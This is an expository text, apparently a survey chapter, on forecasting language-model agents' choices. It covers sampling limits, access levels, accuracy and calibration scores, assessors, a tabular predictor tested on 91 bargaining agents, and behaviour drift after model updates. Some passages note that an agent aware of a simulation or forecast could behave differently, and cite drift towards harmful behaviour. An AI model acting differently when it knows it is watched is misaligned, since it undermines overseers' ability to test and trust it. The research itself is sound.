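# Predicting a language model's decisions without running it in full

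## What a predictor needs to know about a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies now use such models to build agents that shop, negotiate or answer customers for their owners, often without a person approving each step. Anyone who deals with such an agent has a reason to want to know its next choice in advance, much as a salesman would like to know the most a customer will pay.

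Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) contains a small real case. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, traded their belongings through Claude agents. One agent was looking for a bicycle, with up to $100 to spend. Another had an old folding bike in need of repair and asked for around $75. The buying agent offered $55, and the selling agent came back with $65. At that point the seller would have liked to know whether the buying agent would accept. If it would have gone to $70, an offer of $65 gives away five dollars, and if it would have walked away at $65, the offer loses the sale. (It accepted.)

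The target model is the language model, or the agent built on it, whose decision somebody wants to predict. Here it is the buying agent. The predictor makes the forecast, and may be a person, a statistical model or another language model. The predictor's surest method is a full run, which means running the target model, or a copy of it, on the same input until it decides. A full run costs money and requires access that few outsiders have, so cheaper methods matter, as does how much accuracy they lose.

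### How the model arrives at a choice

The model starts from a prompt, the text it receives as input. The buying agent's prompt contained its owner's instructions (what to look for, what to pay, how to bargain) and the conversation so far. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next.

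Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work this through for a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens. The tokens stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request, and their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

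p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator sets. At T = 1 the four probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 87 percent, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 45 percent.

One more step picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, without a random draw. People usually call this "temperature zero", but software has to treat that setting as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. Sampling instead draws a token according to the probabilities, using a pseudo-random number generator whose starting value, the seed, fixes the whole series of draws. Someone who knew the four logits could predict the next token with certainty under greedy decoding, but their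 best guess would be right only 64 percent of the time under sampling at T = 1. Further study of the model would not improve on that unless it revealed the draw itself.

The model appends the chosen token to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and repeats the loop. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before answering. The same loop produces this chain, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so under sampling two runs can diverge at any token in it. A one-word choice may therefore come after several thousand random draws.

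A language model usually runs inside other software, called scaffolding. The scaffolding interprets the model's text as an action, such as sending a message or searching a database, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. It may also contain hand-written rules. A rule that blocked every purchase above $60 would have stopped the bicycle deal whatever the model wrote. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) collected 91 bargaining agents that student teams had built for a competition. All of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, but they differed in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules. A predictor therefore needs to know more about an agent than which model it runs on.

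### The text and the decision in it

A language model's output is the exact text it writes, and its decision is the choice that matters to the predictor. In the bicycle deal, that choice was whether to buy the bike at $65. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, so the agent accepted with "Partner, you drive a fair bargain. $65 it is!" A plainer agent might have written "Agreed, I'll take the bike at your price." Almost every word would be different, but the seller would still have sold the bike for $65.

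A small difference in wording can also change the decision. "I can do $65" and "I can do $55" differ by one number, but only one of them closes the sale. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a command that looks up a customer's order differs by a few tokens from one that hands the case to a human. Whether a difference in wording matters depends on what the scaffolding or the other party does with it.

Predicting the decision is usually a much smaller task than predicting the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only 20 tokens, but the seller only needs to sort them into two groups. The predictor chooses how to divide them. In the negotiation games that Shapira and colleagues use, an agent can accept an offer, reject it and keep talking, or leave for an outside option. They count leaving as a rejection because the offer fails either way. A seller who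 fears losing the customer for good would want to distinguish leaving from rejecting the offer and continuing to talk.

### Four levels of access

How much of this machinery a predictor can see varies from case to case, and four levels cover most of the ground.

At level 1, the predictor has only the agent's past choices. A seller who meets an unfamiliar bot is usually in this position. Shapira and colleagues study the same situation. Their predictor receives some complete earlier games of the same agent and the public state of the current one, but never sees the agent's prompt or code. With this record, one can count how often the agent accepted, fit a statistical model, or show the record to another language model and ask for a guess, but one cannot try out an offer to see what happens.

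At level 2, the predictor can also query the model. It can send its own prompts through the provider's interface, repeat them to see how often the answer changes, and ask the model what it would do in a described case. But these queries may reach only the underlying model. A seller with a Claude account can put the $65 offer to the same Claude model that runs the buying agent, but still has to guess the buyer's instructions.

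It is hard to say in general how much a predictor loses by not seeing the owner's prompt. In the marketplace experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the tone of the instructions. The same folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller and $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers earned after Anthropic adjusted for their asking prices. This was a single pilot among colleagues, so it is only weak evidence that tone has no effect. The owner's prompt also contains asking prices and budgets, which are more useful to a predictor than the tone.

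A level-3 predictor has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Some developers publish them. With the weights, the predictor can run the model on its own machines and read the logits directly, whereas a level-2 predictor may have to estimate the same probabilities from many repeated answers. It can also inspect the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing the logits, which may reveal a choice before the text does. The predictor may still not know the prompt or the scaffolding.

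At level 4 the predictor has the weights, the exact prompt, the seed and the serving setup, which includes the hardware, the software and how the server groups requests. This permits an exact replay, a full run that reproduces the target's output token for token. Hydari and Iqbal explain why by induction. If two copies of a model start from the same text and the same random number generator state, and equal texts always give equal logits, then both copies draw the same first token. Their texts are still equal, so they draw the same second token, and so on. On a shared server, however, equal texts can give different logits, even at temperature zero. For an agent with tools, the predictor also needs a record of what each tool returned, because web pages and databases can change even when the seed is fixed.

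Some predictors fall between these levels. A firm that builds its agent on a rented model knows the prompt exactly but never sees the weights. It can run the model in full by sending the same prompt again, but it cannot guarantee that the run will repeat exactly.

### Why the full run is the yardstick, and why it is dear

A full run requires no theory of the target model's goals. It uses the same process that will produce the real decision, so any error comes from chance or from a difference between the trial and the real event. Methods that use less computation add errors of their own, so the full run is the natural baseline for judging them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) develops a branch of game theory in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another whose source code is available. It assumes that the simulated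 agent either does not learn of the simulation or cannot react to it. This assumption matters because an agent that recognised a rehearsal could behave differently in it.

A predictor can copy a language model as a file, an option nobody has with human beings. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that current methods could predict some human choices fairly well from statistical patterns, but that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had similarly argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a machine that reliably predicted such a choice would have to contain, in effect, a second copy of the person.

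Running a language model costs money, and most of the cost can come from its reasoning chain. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen-4B, a small open model, used an average of 8,728 tokens per answer on test questions with its reasoning mode on and 1,943 with it off. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 evaluation runs of larger and smaller models and found that internal reasoning often accounts for most of the cost.

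Current prices show roughly how large the gap is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the prompt is 2,000 tokens long and the chain is as long as the average Qwen answer, reading the prompt costs 1.6 cents and writing the chain costs about 35 cents. If the same model reads the same prompt and replies with only "accept" or "reject", the total is about 1.6 cents, so the full run costs some 23 times as much. This chain length comes from test questions. Negotiating the price of a bicycle might take far fewer tokens, while an agent that calls its model dozens of times before deciding would use many more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also notes that hidden reasoning tokens make the cost of a call hard to predict, and that repeated calls with the same query have varied substantially in cost.

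The one-word forecast takes little compute because it leaves out the reasoning, but the reasoning may determine the choice. In the Qwen comparison, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 77.1 percent when reasoning was on, so the model must have changed its answer on at least 24 of every hundred questions. Those questions had correct answers, and a decision about a $65 offer for a bicycle does not, so the result only suggests that reasoning could change the model's decision there too.

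Decision theorists also care about what prediction requires, because some arguments against causal decision theory (CDT) assume a predictor who profits from foreseeing a choice. CDT is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences while treating any earlier prediction as fixed. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who profits in this way from a buyer who follows CDT, and they observe that a seller who knew the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly. The predictor doesn't need an exact copy of the agent, since Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, count a sufficiently good model of an agent among the things that give rise to such problems.

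## Deciding what to predict and how to score the forecast

The seller of the folding bike wanted to know whether the buying agent would accept one particular offer of $65. Someone running a marketplace with thousands of such agents might care only about the share of $65 offers that are accepted, and an engineer debugging the agent might want the exact message it will send. A predictor can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the others, so the first step is to decide which forecast is needed.

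A rate is often easier to forecast than a single decision, because individual surprises cancel out. If agents accept a certain kind of offer 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, they will accept roughly 800 of 1,000 offers, give or take about 13. That forecast doesn't identify which offers they will reject. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies a 

similar task, in which a language model reads a test's description and estimates another model's overall score.

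Forecasting the exact text is the strictest task, and few people need it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models translate the same written requirement into a logical formula five times, and even with output this precise, it counts equivalent formulas as one answer.

### Accuracy and the base-rate trap

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. A predictor's edge is its accuracy minus that of the base-rate forecast, which always names the target's most common choice. If an agent accepts 900 of 1,000 offers, the base-rate forecast is "accept" every time, and it is right 90 percent of the time without using any information about individual offers. A predictor with 91 percent accuracy on the same offers has an edge of only one percentage point.

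Such a predictor might have forecast 30 rejections, 20 of them correctly, and acceptance for everything else. It would then be right on 910 offers and would still have missed 80 of the 100 rejections. The whole edge rests on those 30 cases, and a fair coin would split 30 cases at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. (Catching 20 rejections may still be worth something to the seller, but that depends on what a lost sale costs.)

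One remedy is to divide the gain over a baseline by the largest possible gain, which here gives one point out of ten. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores forecasts this way, with a predictor that has not read the target model's explanation of its own behaviour as the baseline. The baseline needs to be measured again whenever the target model changes. When *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated, a predictor that never saw the rules improved from 73.0 to 78.5 percent. The model had become more predictable in general, so there was less room for the stated rules to improve the forecast.

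### Scores for probabilities and rates

Many predictors give a probability instead of a plain "accept" or "reject". The AUC, or area under the curve (also written AUROC), measures how well these probabilities rank the offers. It is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher number than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. For example, if a predictor gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three accepted offers and 0.7 and 0.3 to two rejected ones, only one of the six pairs (0.6 against 0.7) is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The base-rate forecast gives every offer the same probability, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, no matter how often the target accepts.

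Halving all the predictor's probabilities would leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC doesn't measure calibration. A predictor is calibrated if the agent accepts 80 percent of the offers forecast at 80 percent, and likewise for other forecasts. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and actual acceptance rates. If the agent accepts 70 of 100 offers forecast at 80 percent and 40 of 100 forecast at 40 percent, the gaps are ten points and zero, so the error is five points. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without telling offers apart, for example by forecasting 90 percent for every offer to an agent that accepts 90 percent of them. Language models asked for probabilities often have the opposite problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that their probabilities were poorly calibrated for individual cases,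 but that in many tasks the models were more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, its expected value is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when the predictor reports q itself, so the score rewards an honest forecast. The second term is the same whatever the predictor reports, and equals 0.16 when q = 0.8.

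For rates, researchers often report the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions. Correlation does not detect an error that shifts every forecast by the same amount. Suppose a predictor expects the agent to accept 90, 70 and 40 percent of offers at $55, $65 and $75, and the true figures are 80, 60 and 30. The correlation is 1, although every forecast is ten points too high. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch when it used prompts to push language models towards set levels of a tendency, from −3 to +3. One tendency was making claims about things the model does not know. For Llama 3.2, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was 0.95, but the measured level stayed negative even when the prompt asked for a positive one.

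### The limit that sampling sets

The limit on guessing a single sampled token applies to a whole decision too. Suppose the target picks A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and the predictor cannot know the random draw. A forecast of A is right with probability q, and a forecast of B with probability 1 − q. A predictor that says A only some of the time, with probability r, is right with probability

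rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

This is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it cannot exceed max(q, 1 − q), whatever the forecast. The average of this limit over all test cases is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, ignoring errors in measuring what the target did.

An independent replay, meaning a full run with a fresh seed, is a predictor of this kind with r = q, because it produces A with the same probability as the target. It matches the target with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.8 that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, well below the 0.80 from always predicting A. Taking the majority of five replays recovers most of the lost accuracy. The majority is A with probability 0.942, so the forecast is right with probability 0.942 × 0.8 + 0.058 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

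| Probability q of choosing A | Best possible forecast | One independent replay | Majority of five replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

When q is above one half, a single replay falls short of the best forecast by (1 − q)(2q − 1). This shortfall is largest at q = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points.

A full run with an unknown seed can predict less accurately than a good statistic. A seller whose records show the agent accepting offers like this one 80 percent of the time can predict "accept" and be right 80 percent of the time. If the seller instead ran one replay and predicted the same decision, accuracy would drop to 68 percent. But the statistic has to come from similar offers. Suppose the agent accepts half of all offers with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, and the seller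 cannot tell which half an offer belongs to. Predicting from the overall record is then 50 percent accurate, while predicting from one replay is about 90 percent accurate.

In practice nobody knows q, so people usually estimate it by repeating the prompt and counting the answers. *LUMOS* (2026) runs each multiple-choice question eleven times, once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling, and takes the share of the most frequent answer. This share is too high on average, because chance alone can put one answer ahead. A model that picks each of two answers half the time has a ceiling of 0.5, but its most frequent answer over eleven runs has an average share of about 62 percent. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) shows that a bound on this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. It also shows how to divide a fixed budget of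 B calls when estimating an average over many prompts, which is to use about √(πB/8) prompts and repeat each about √(8B/π) times. A budget of 1,000 calls would cover about 20 prompts, each repeated about 50 times.

One can instead estimate how often one replay would match by counting the pairs of runs that agree. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* uses this measure for its formulas. If four of five runs give the same answer, six of the ten pairs agree, so the estimate is 0.6.

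The ceiling on forecast accuracy can be high even with sampling on. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had four models repeat a grading task at temperature 1 and measured how far each agreed with itself. Agreement ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single replay loses little on such a task, but it might lose more when a price is close to an agent's limit.

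### Being right and choosing an option

Much of the research on forecasting single answers is about whether the model will be correct, since test questions come with an answer key. Predicting which option the model will pick is a different task. If a model guesses at random among four options, always predicting that it will be wrong is 75 percent accurate, but no method can predict its choice with more than 25 percent accuracy.

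A model's answer can also be easy to predict when its correctness is not. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small model answered difficult science questions many times each. On half of the questions, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, so its choice was easy to predict from a few earlier runs. But the majority answer on those questions was wrong half the time.

A forecast of "correct" reveals the model's choice to someone who has the answer key, but "wrong" still leaves several options open. The bicycle example has no answer key. A predictor that is good at the task may also start solving it instead of predicting the other model's answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) guards against this by instructing its predictor, a language model, to predict the other model's behaviour and "not to answer the question yourself".

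### What assessors have achieved

An assessor is a model that predicts another system's success on a given item before that system attempts it. To build one, researchers run the target system on thousands of questions, mark the answers, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the question. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) notes that an ideal assessor's only error would come from the target's randomness.

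Real assessors fall well short of that. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) combined four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three simple classifiers, and trained each combination for each of 41 language models, giving 492 pairs of model and assessor. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, most pairs did about as well as random or constant forecasts, and the best had an AUC near 0.7.

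Ranking model-assessor pairs by the assessor's score alone would favour a model that always fails, because its results are perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore let the assessor reject questions, and measured the share each pair could accept while keeping the error rate on accepted questions below 5, 10 or 20 percent. That share fell sharply when they lowered the limit from 20 to 10 percent. It was also lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a second test whose questions the assessors had not seen.

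Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better results by describing each question by what it demands. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and added a 19th number for how hard the answer was to guess. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

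| Assessor's input | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Once the ratings existed, training the first assessor took 4 seconds per target model on a laptop processor. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. Probabilities based on the ratings were also well calibrated, with an average error of about one point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

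The gap between 0.7 and 0.84 may not be due only to better methods. Zhou and colleagues pooled 63 tasks of very different difficulty, and part of the AUC may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones, which is easier than telling hard questions from easy ones within a single test. In the supplement to the study's *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that three features alone (how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how guessable it is) gave an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. They also point out that lucky guesses, sampling and imperfect marking limit any assessor's score. In a manual check, 98 of 100 marks were right, and that error rate would lower even a flawless assessor's accuracy by about two percentage points.

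A predictor of decisions has to account for tendencies as well as ability, because an agent that can afford $65 may still be inclined to refuse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added ratings of tendencies, such as risk aversion, to the ability ratings. On six existing tests, this raised the AUC by 0.019 when the test was new to the assessor and by a negligible 0.0015 when it was not. However, they were predicting success, and tendencies may matter more where there is no correct answer.

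### Checking a claimed accuracy

Four questions help in judging a figure such as "91 percent accurate".

1. Did the predictor face new cases, and how new were they? The word-vector assessor went from an AUC of 0.81 to worse than chance when the benchmark changed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that good results on one prediction task often failed to carry over to another task built from the same dataset.

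2. What would the base-rate forecast have scored on the same cases? If a report gives accuracy without the share of the target's most common choice, nobody can work out the edge.

3. How high is the ceiling? An accuracy of 75 percent is close to the best possible if the target's randomness caps it at 78, and mediocre if the cap is 99. A score clearly above the cap suggests that the predictor knew the seed or had seen the answers, or that somebody estimated the cap badly.

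4. Did the target know about the forecast? A buying agent that learns the seller expects it to accept $65 may hold out for $60, and a test in which the target knew nothing of the forecast would not reveal this.

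## Forecasting from records of past choices

To forecast whether an agent will accept an offer, a seller (or a firm that sells forecasts) collects past decisions by many agents and describes each decision with the same features. It then fits a statistical model that estimates the probability of acceptance from those features, and adjusts the model using the target agent's few recorded decisions.

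The record for the folding bike might include rows like these. Only the last is real. It is the $65 offer for a bike with a $75 asking price, after the buyer had offered $55.

| Agent | Offer as a share of the asking price | Buyer's previous offer | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |
| Buyer B | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Target, earlier game | 0.92 | 0.70 | No |
| Target, now | 0.87 | 0.73 | ? |

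A handful of decisions is too few to fit a model from scratch, but other agents may behave differently from the target. A simple compromise is to count the other agents as if they were m extra decisions by the target. If they accept a share p of offers like this one, and the target has accepted k out of n, the estimate is

(m·p + k) / (m + n)

With p = 0.6 and m = 6, the estimate is 46 percent for a target that has accepted one offer out of four, and 35 percent for one that has accepted four out of 16. m should be larger when the other agents are more alike. The predictors below do something similar for all kinds of offer at once.

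### A test on 91 unfamiliar agents

Shapira and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, using known agents from GLEE, a framework for economic games played in ordinary language. In GLEE's tournament, 13 models from six companies, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had played about 62,000 games under identical prompts. The targets were the 91 student-built agents, which had played 4,921 games in total. The known agents differed only in the underlying model, while the targets differed mainly in the prompts and code around it. A predictor that had only learned to tell models apart would therefore have done badly.

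In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and delay usually shrinks what they receive. In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price for one item. The student agents attached a message to each offer. The predictor received between 0 and 16 of the target's earlier games and had to forecast whether the target would accept each offer in its other games. Bargaining games averaged about three such decisions and negotiation games 1.3, so even 16 games supply only a few dozen examples.

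Each decision fills one row of a table. Some columns describe the state of the game, such as the round, the current offer, and the offers and answers from the last five rounds. Others hold the messages, which a small text encoder converts to numbers. Another set of columns identifies the agent that made the decision.

The remaining columns come from what Shapira and colleagues call an observer, a small language model with one to three billion parameters. Its prompt contains the public state of the game and the dialogue, and ends just before the word "accept" or "reject" would appear. The researchers discard the observer's answer and keep its hidden state, the activations at that point averaged over layers 60 to 90 percent of the way through the network. They don't train the observer for this task or give it the target's earlier games.

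All these columns go into TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN has already learned from many other tables, so it doesn't need a training run for each new problem, as most classifiers do. It takes the labelled rows and the new row together and returns a probability, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Here it received up to 3,000 decisions by the known agents plus those from the target's K games.

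In bargaining, the AUC was about 0.67 with no earlier games by the target. It rose to 0.75 with four games, 0.79 with eight and 0.83 with 16. In negotiation, the version with the best final score started at about 0.81 and rose by only 0.04, perhaps because the price and the value of walking away already determine most answers. The table below gives the results at K = 16, using the best of three observers for each game.

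| Predictor | AUC, bargaining | AUC, negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN with observer | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| TabPFN without observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

The observer added four to five points. The full predictor also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by six to seven points, even though Gemini is far larger than the observers and the targets also ran on Gemini models. Running all three observers over about 200,000 decisions took only about 80 hours of GPU time, or roughly 1.4 seconds per decision.

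### What each kind of information contributes

Shapira and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time. These figures are again for K = 16, with Google's Gemma-2-2B as the observer.

| Information removed | AUC, bargaining | AUC, negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| State of the game | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Observer's hidden state | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Encoded messages | 0.833 | 0.815 |
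| Agent's identity | 0.779 | 0.817 |

Negotiation forecasts become much less accurate without the state of the game as an input. The observer model's input also includes the price, but its hidden state is a poor substitute for the number itself. The encoded messages add little once the observer's hidden state is included, since the observer's input already contains the same dialogue.

Without the identity columns, the target's own games stay in the table but are not marked as the target's. The predictor still keeps about two-thirds of what it gained from 16 games in bargaining, and about nine-tenths in negotiation. A likely reason is that the students' contest used only ten bargaining set-ups and eight negotiation set-ups, compared with 384 and 576 in the GLEE tournament. The target's earlier games therefore show how an agent responds under the same stakes and deadlines as in the test, as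 well as how this particular agent differs from others. A seller whose records concern other goods at other prices would probably gain less.

The observer's own answer is a poor forecast. The probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to "accept" had an AUC of 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation, which is worse than chance. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with an AUC of 0.72 in negotiation. Adding Gemma's answer to the game-state columns raised the bargaining AUC from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding its hidden state raised it to 0.793. The answer is a single number, whereas the hidden state contains more of what the observer has computed about the situation, and TabPFN can learn from the labelled rows which parts are associated with acceptance.

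### Forecasting the next offer

A seller may also want to know what price the buyer will name next. Shapira and colleagues scored these forecasts with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the target's average offer, and negative for a worse one. With 16 earlier games, adding the observer cut the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473. In negotiation, adding it made no clear difference, because the predictor already had an R² of 0.86 without it.

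Direct prompting predicted these numbers much less accurately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same 16 games in its prompt, had a median R² of −0.3 in bargaining and 0.51 in negotiation. A language model writes a number token by token, so a wrong first digit can put an offer thousands of dollars off. Shapira and colleagues suggest that writing numbers this way suits calibrated estimates poorly, and that examples in a prompt help less with a continuous quantity than with a yes-or-no answer. The prompted model also has no access to the thousands of decisions by other agents.

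Gemini made all these forecasts with its reasoning switched off, so they may understate what prompting can do. In a pilot on accept-or-reject forecasts for five targets per game, allowing up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised Gemini's bargaining AUC at K = 16 from 0.73 to 0.81, while the full predictor scored 0.88 on the same cases. With eight games, both scored 0.86. In negotiation at K = 16, however, reasoning lowered Gemini's AUC from 0.72 to 0.64. These differences are uncertain because the pilot had so few targets, and a newer model might do better.

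### Moves in repeated games

The record can also come from one long game against the same opponent. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots in 300-round games, which gave 90,000 moves per model. They then used AlphaEvolve to search for short programs that forecast a model's next move from the moves and rewards so far. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. Here, the score rewarded both accurate forecasts and simple code.

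If a player chose at random, the best forecast would be a probability of one-third for each move. For all four models, the discovered programs gave the actual moves substantially higher probabilities than that. The programs also forecast moves better than an established formula from behavioural economics and, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, better than a flexible neural network trained on the same games.

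The simplest programs that still forecast well keep two tallies. The first records how well each move has done, which in most of the programs depends on what both players did in the previous round. The second records the opponent's habits. The program for GPT OSS 120B, the weakest player of the four, counts only how often the opponent has played each move, while the programs for the two Gemini models count how often one move follows another. A forecaster who knows these tallies can work out which reply the model is likely to prefer.

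The bots probably made the models easier to forecast. Many bots followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, and a model that has detected the pattern has an obvious best reply. The model's next move might be much harder to guess against an opponent without a fixed pattern.

In other games, knowing which model is playing may be nearly enough to predict its choices. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) examined a game in which the players alternately take a payoff or pass the choice to the other. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always chose "take" at most decision points. A base-rate forecast would do very well there, leaving little room for other methods to improve on it.

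A forecaster can also match the target to a textbook strategy and predict that the target will keep following it. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses classifiers trained on artificial games to assign these strategy labels. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, however, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared 20,000 ten-round records of language models' play with four textbook strategies, and most records fitted none of them exactly.

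### After a model update

A record of one model's choices may not predict its successor's, and providers replace their models within months. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the same form and instructions. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, favoured accepting 10 percent. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. Noise alone doesn't explain the change, because rerunning either version on about two dozen of the papers changed only one verdict.

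Using Opus 4.6's complete record of verdicts to forecast those of Opus 5.5 would have given the right answer on 88 of the 183 papers, or 48 percent, while always forecasting "reject" would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The old record would still have been useful for ranking the papers, with an AUC of about 0.71, because Opus 4.6 had also accepted every paper that Opus 5.5 accepted.

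The two versions differed far more in their cut-off for acceptance than in how they ranked the papers. Their percentile ranks for 57 other papers had a correlation of 0.73. When Guo counted each version's top 30 percent as accepted, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 under their raw ratings. After an update, a predictor can likewise keep the old ranking of cases and estimate a new cut-off from some fresh decisions.

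How far the cut-off will move is hard to predict. In eleven updates from one generation of Claude, Gemini or GPT models to the next, the share of accepted papers fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six and changed by no more than 12 in the other five. Changes in individual decisions are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs that a model would start failing on a particular case after an update. On one coding test, a signal based on changes in the model's token probabilities scored 0.80 (chance is 0.5) for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but 0.59 for the next update.

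A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that researchers ran twice on ChatGPT-5, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider was free to update the model behind that name, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports drift between June and August under a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. Anyone relying on an old record therefore needs to keep checking it against new decisions, whether or not the provider has announced an update.

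### Changed prompts and unfamiliar stakes

The owner of an agent can also change its prompt without telling anyone. In Guo's experiment, the software that ran the Claude models had a long system prompt. Replacing it with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance share from 82 to 57 percent on the smaller sample, but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A predictor therefore can't assume that a prompt change will have little effect on one model because it had little effect on another.

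Changes to the decision procedure can have larger effects. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round when it chose directly, and 27.8 when it forecast the employer's move and the experimenters' procedure selected the best reply to that forecast. A record of its direct choices would be a poor guide to its moves under the second procedure, even though the model and the game were the same.

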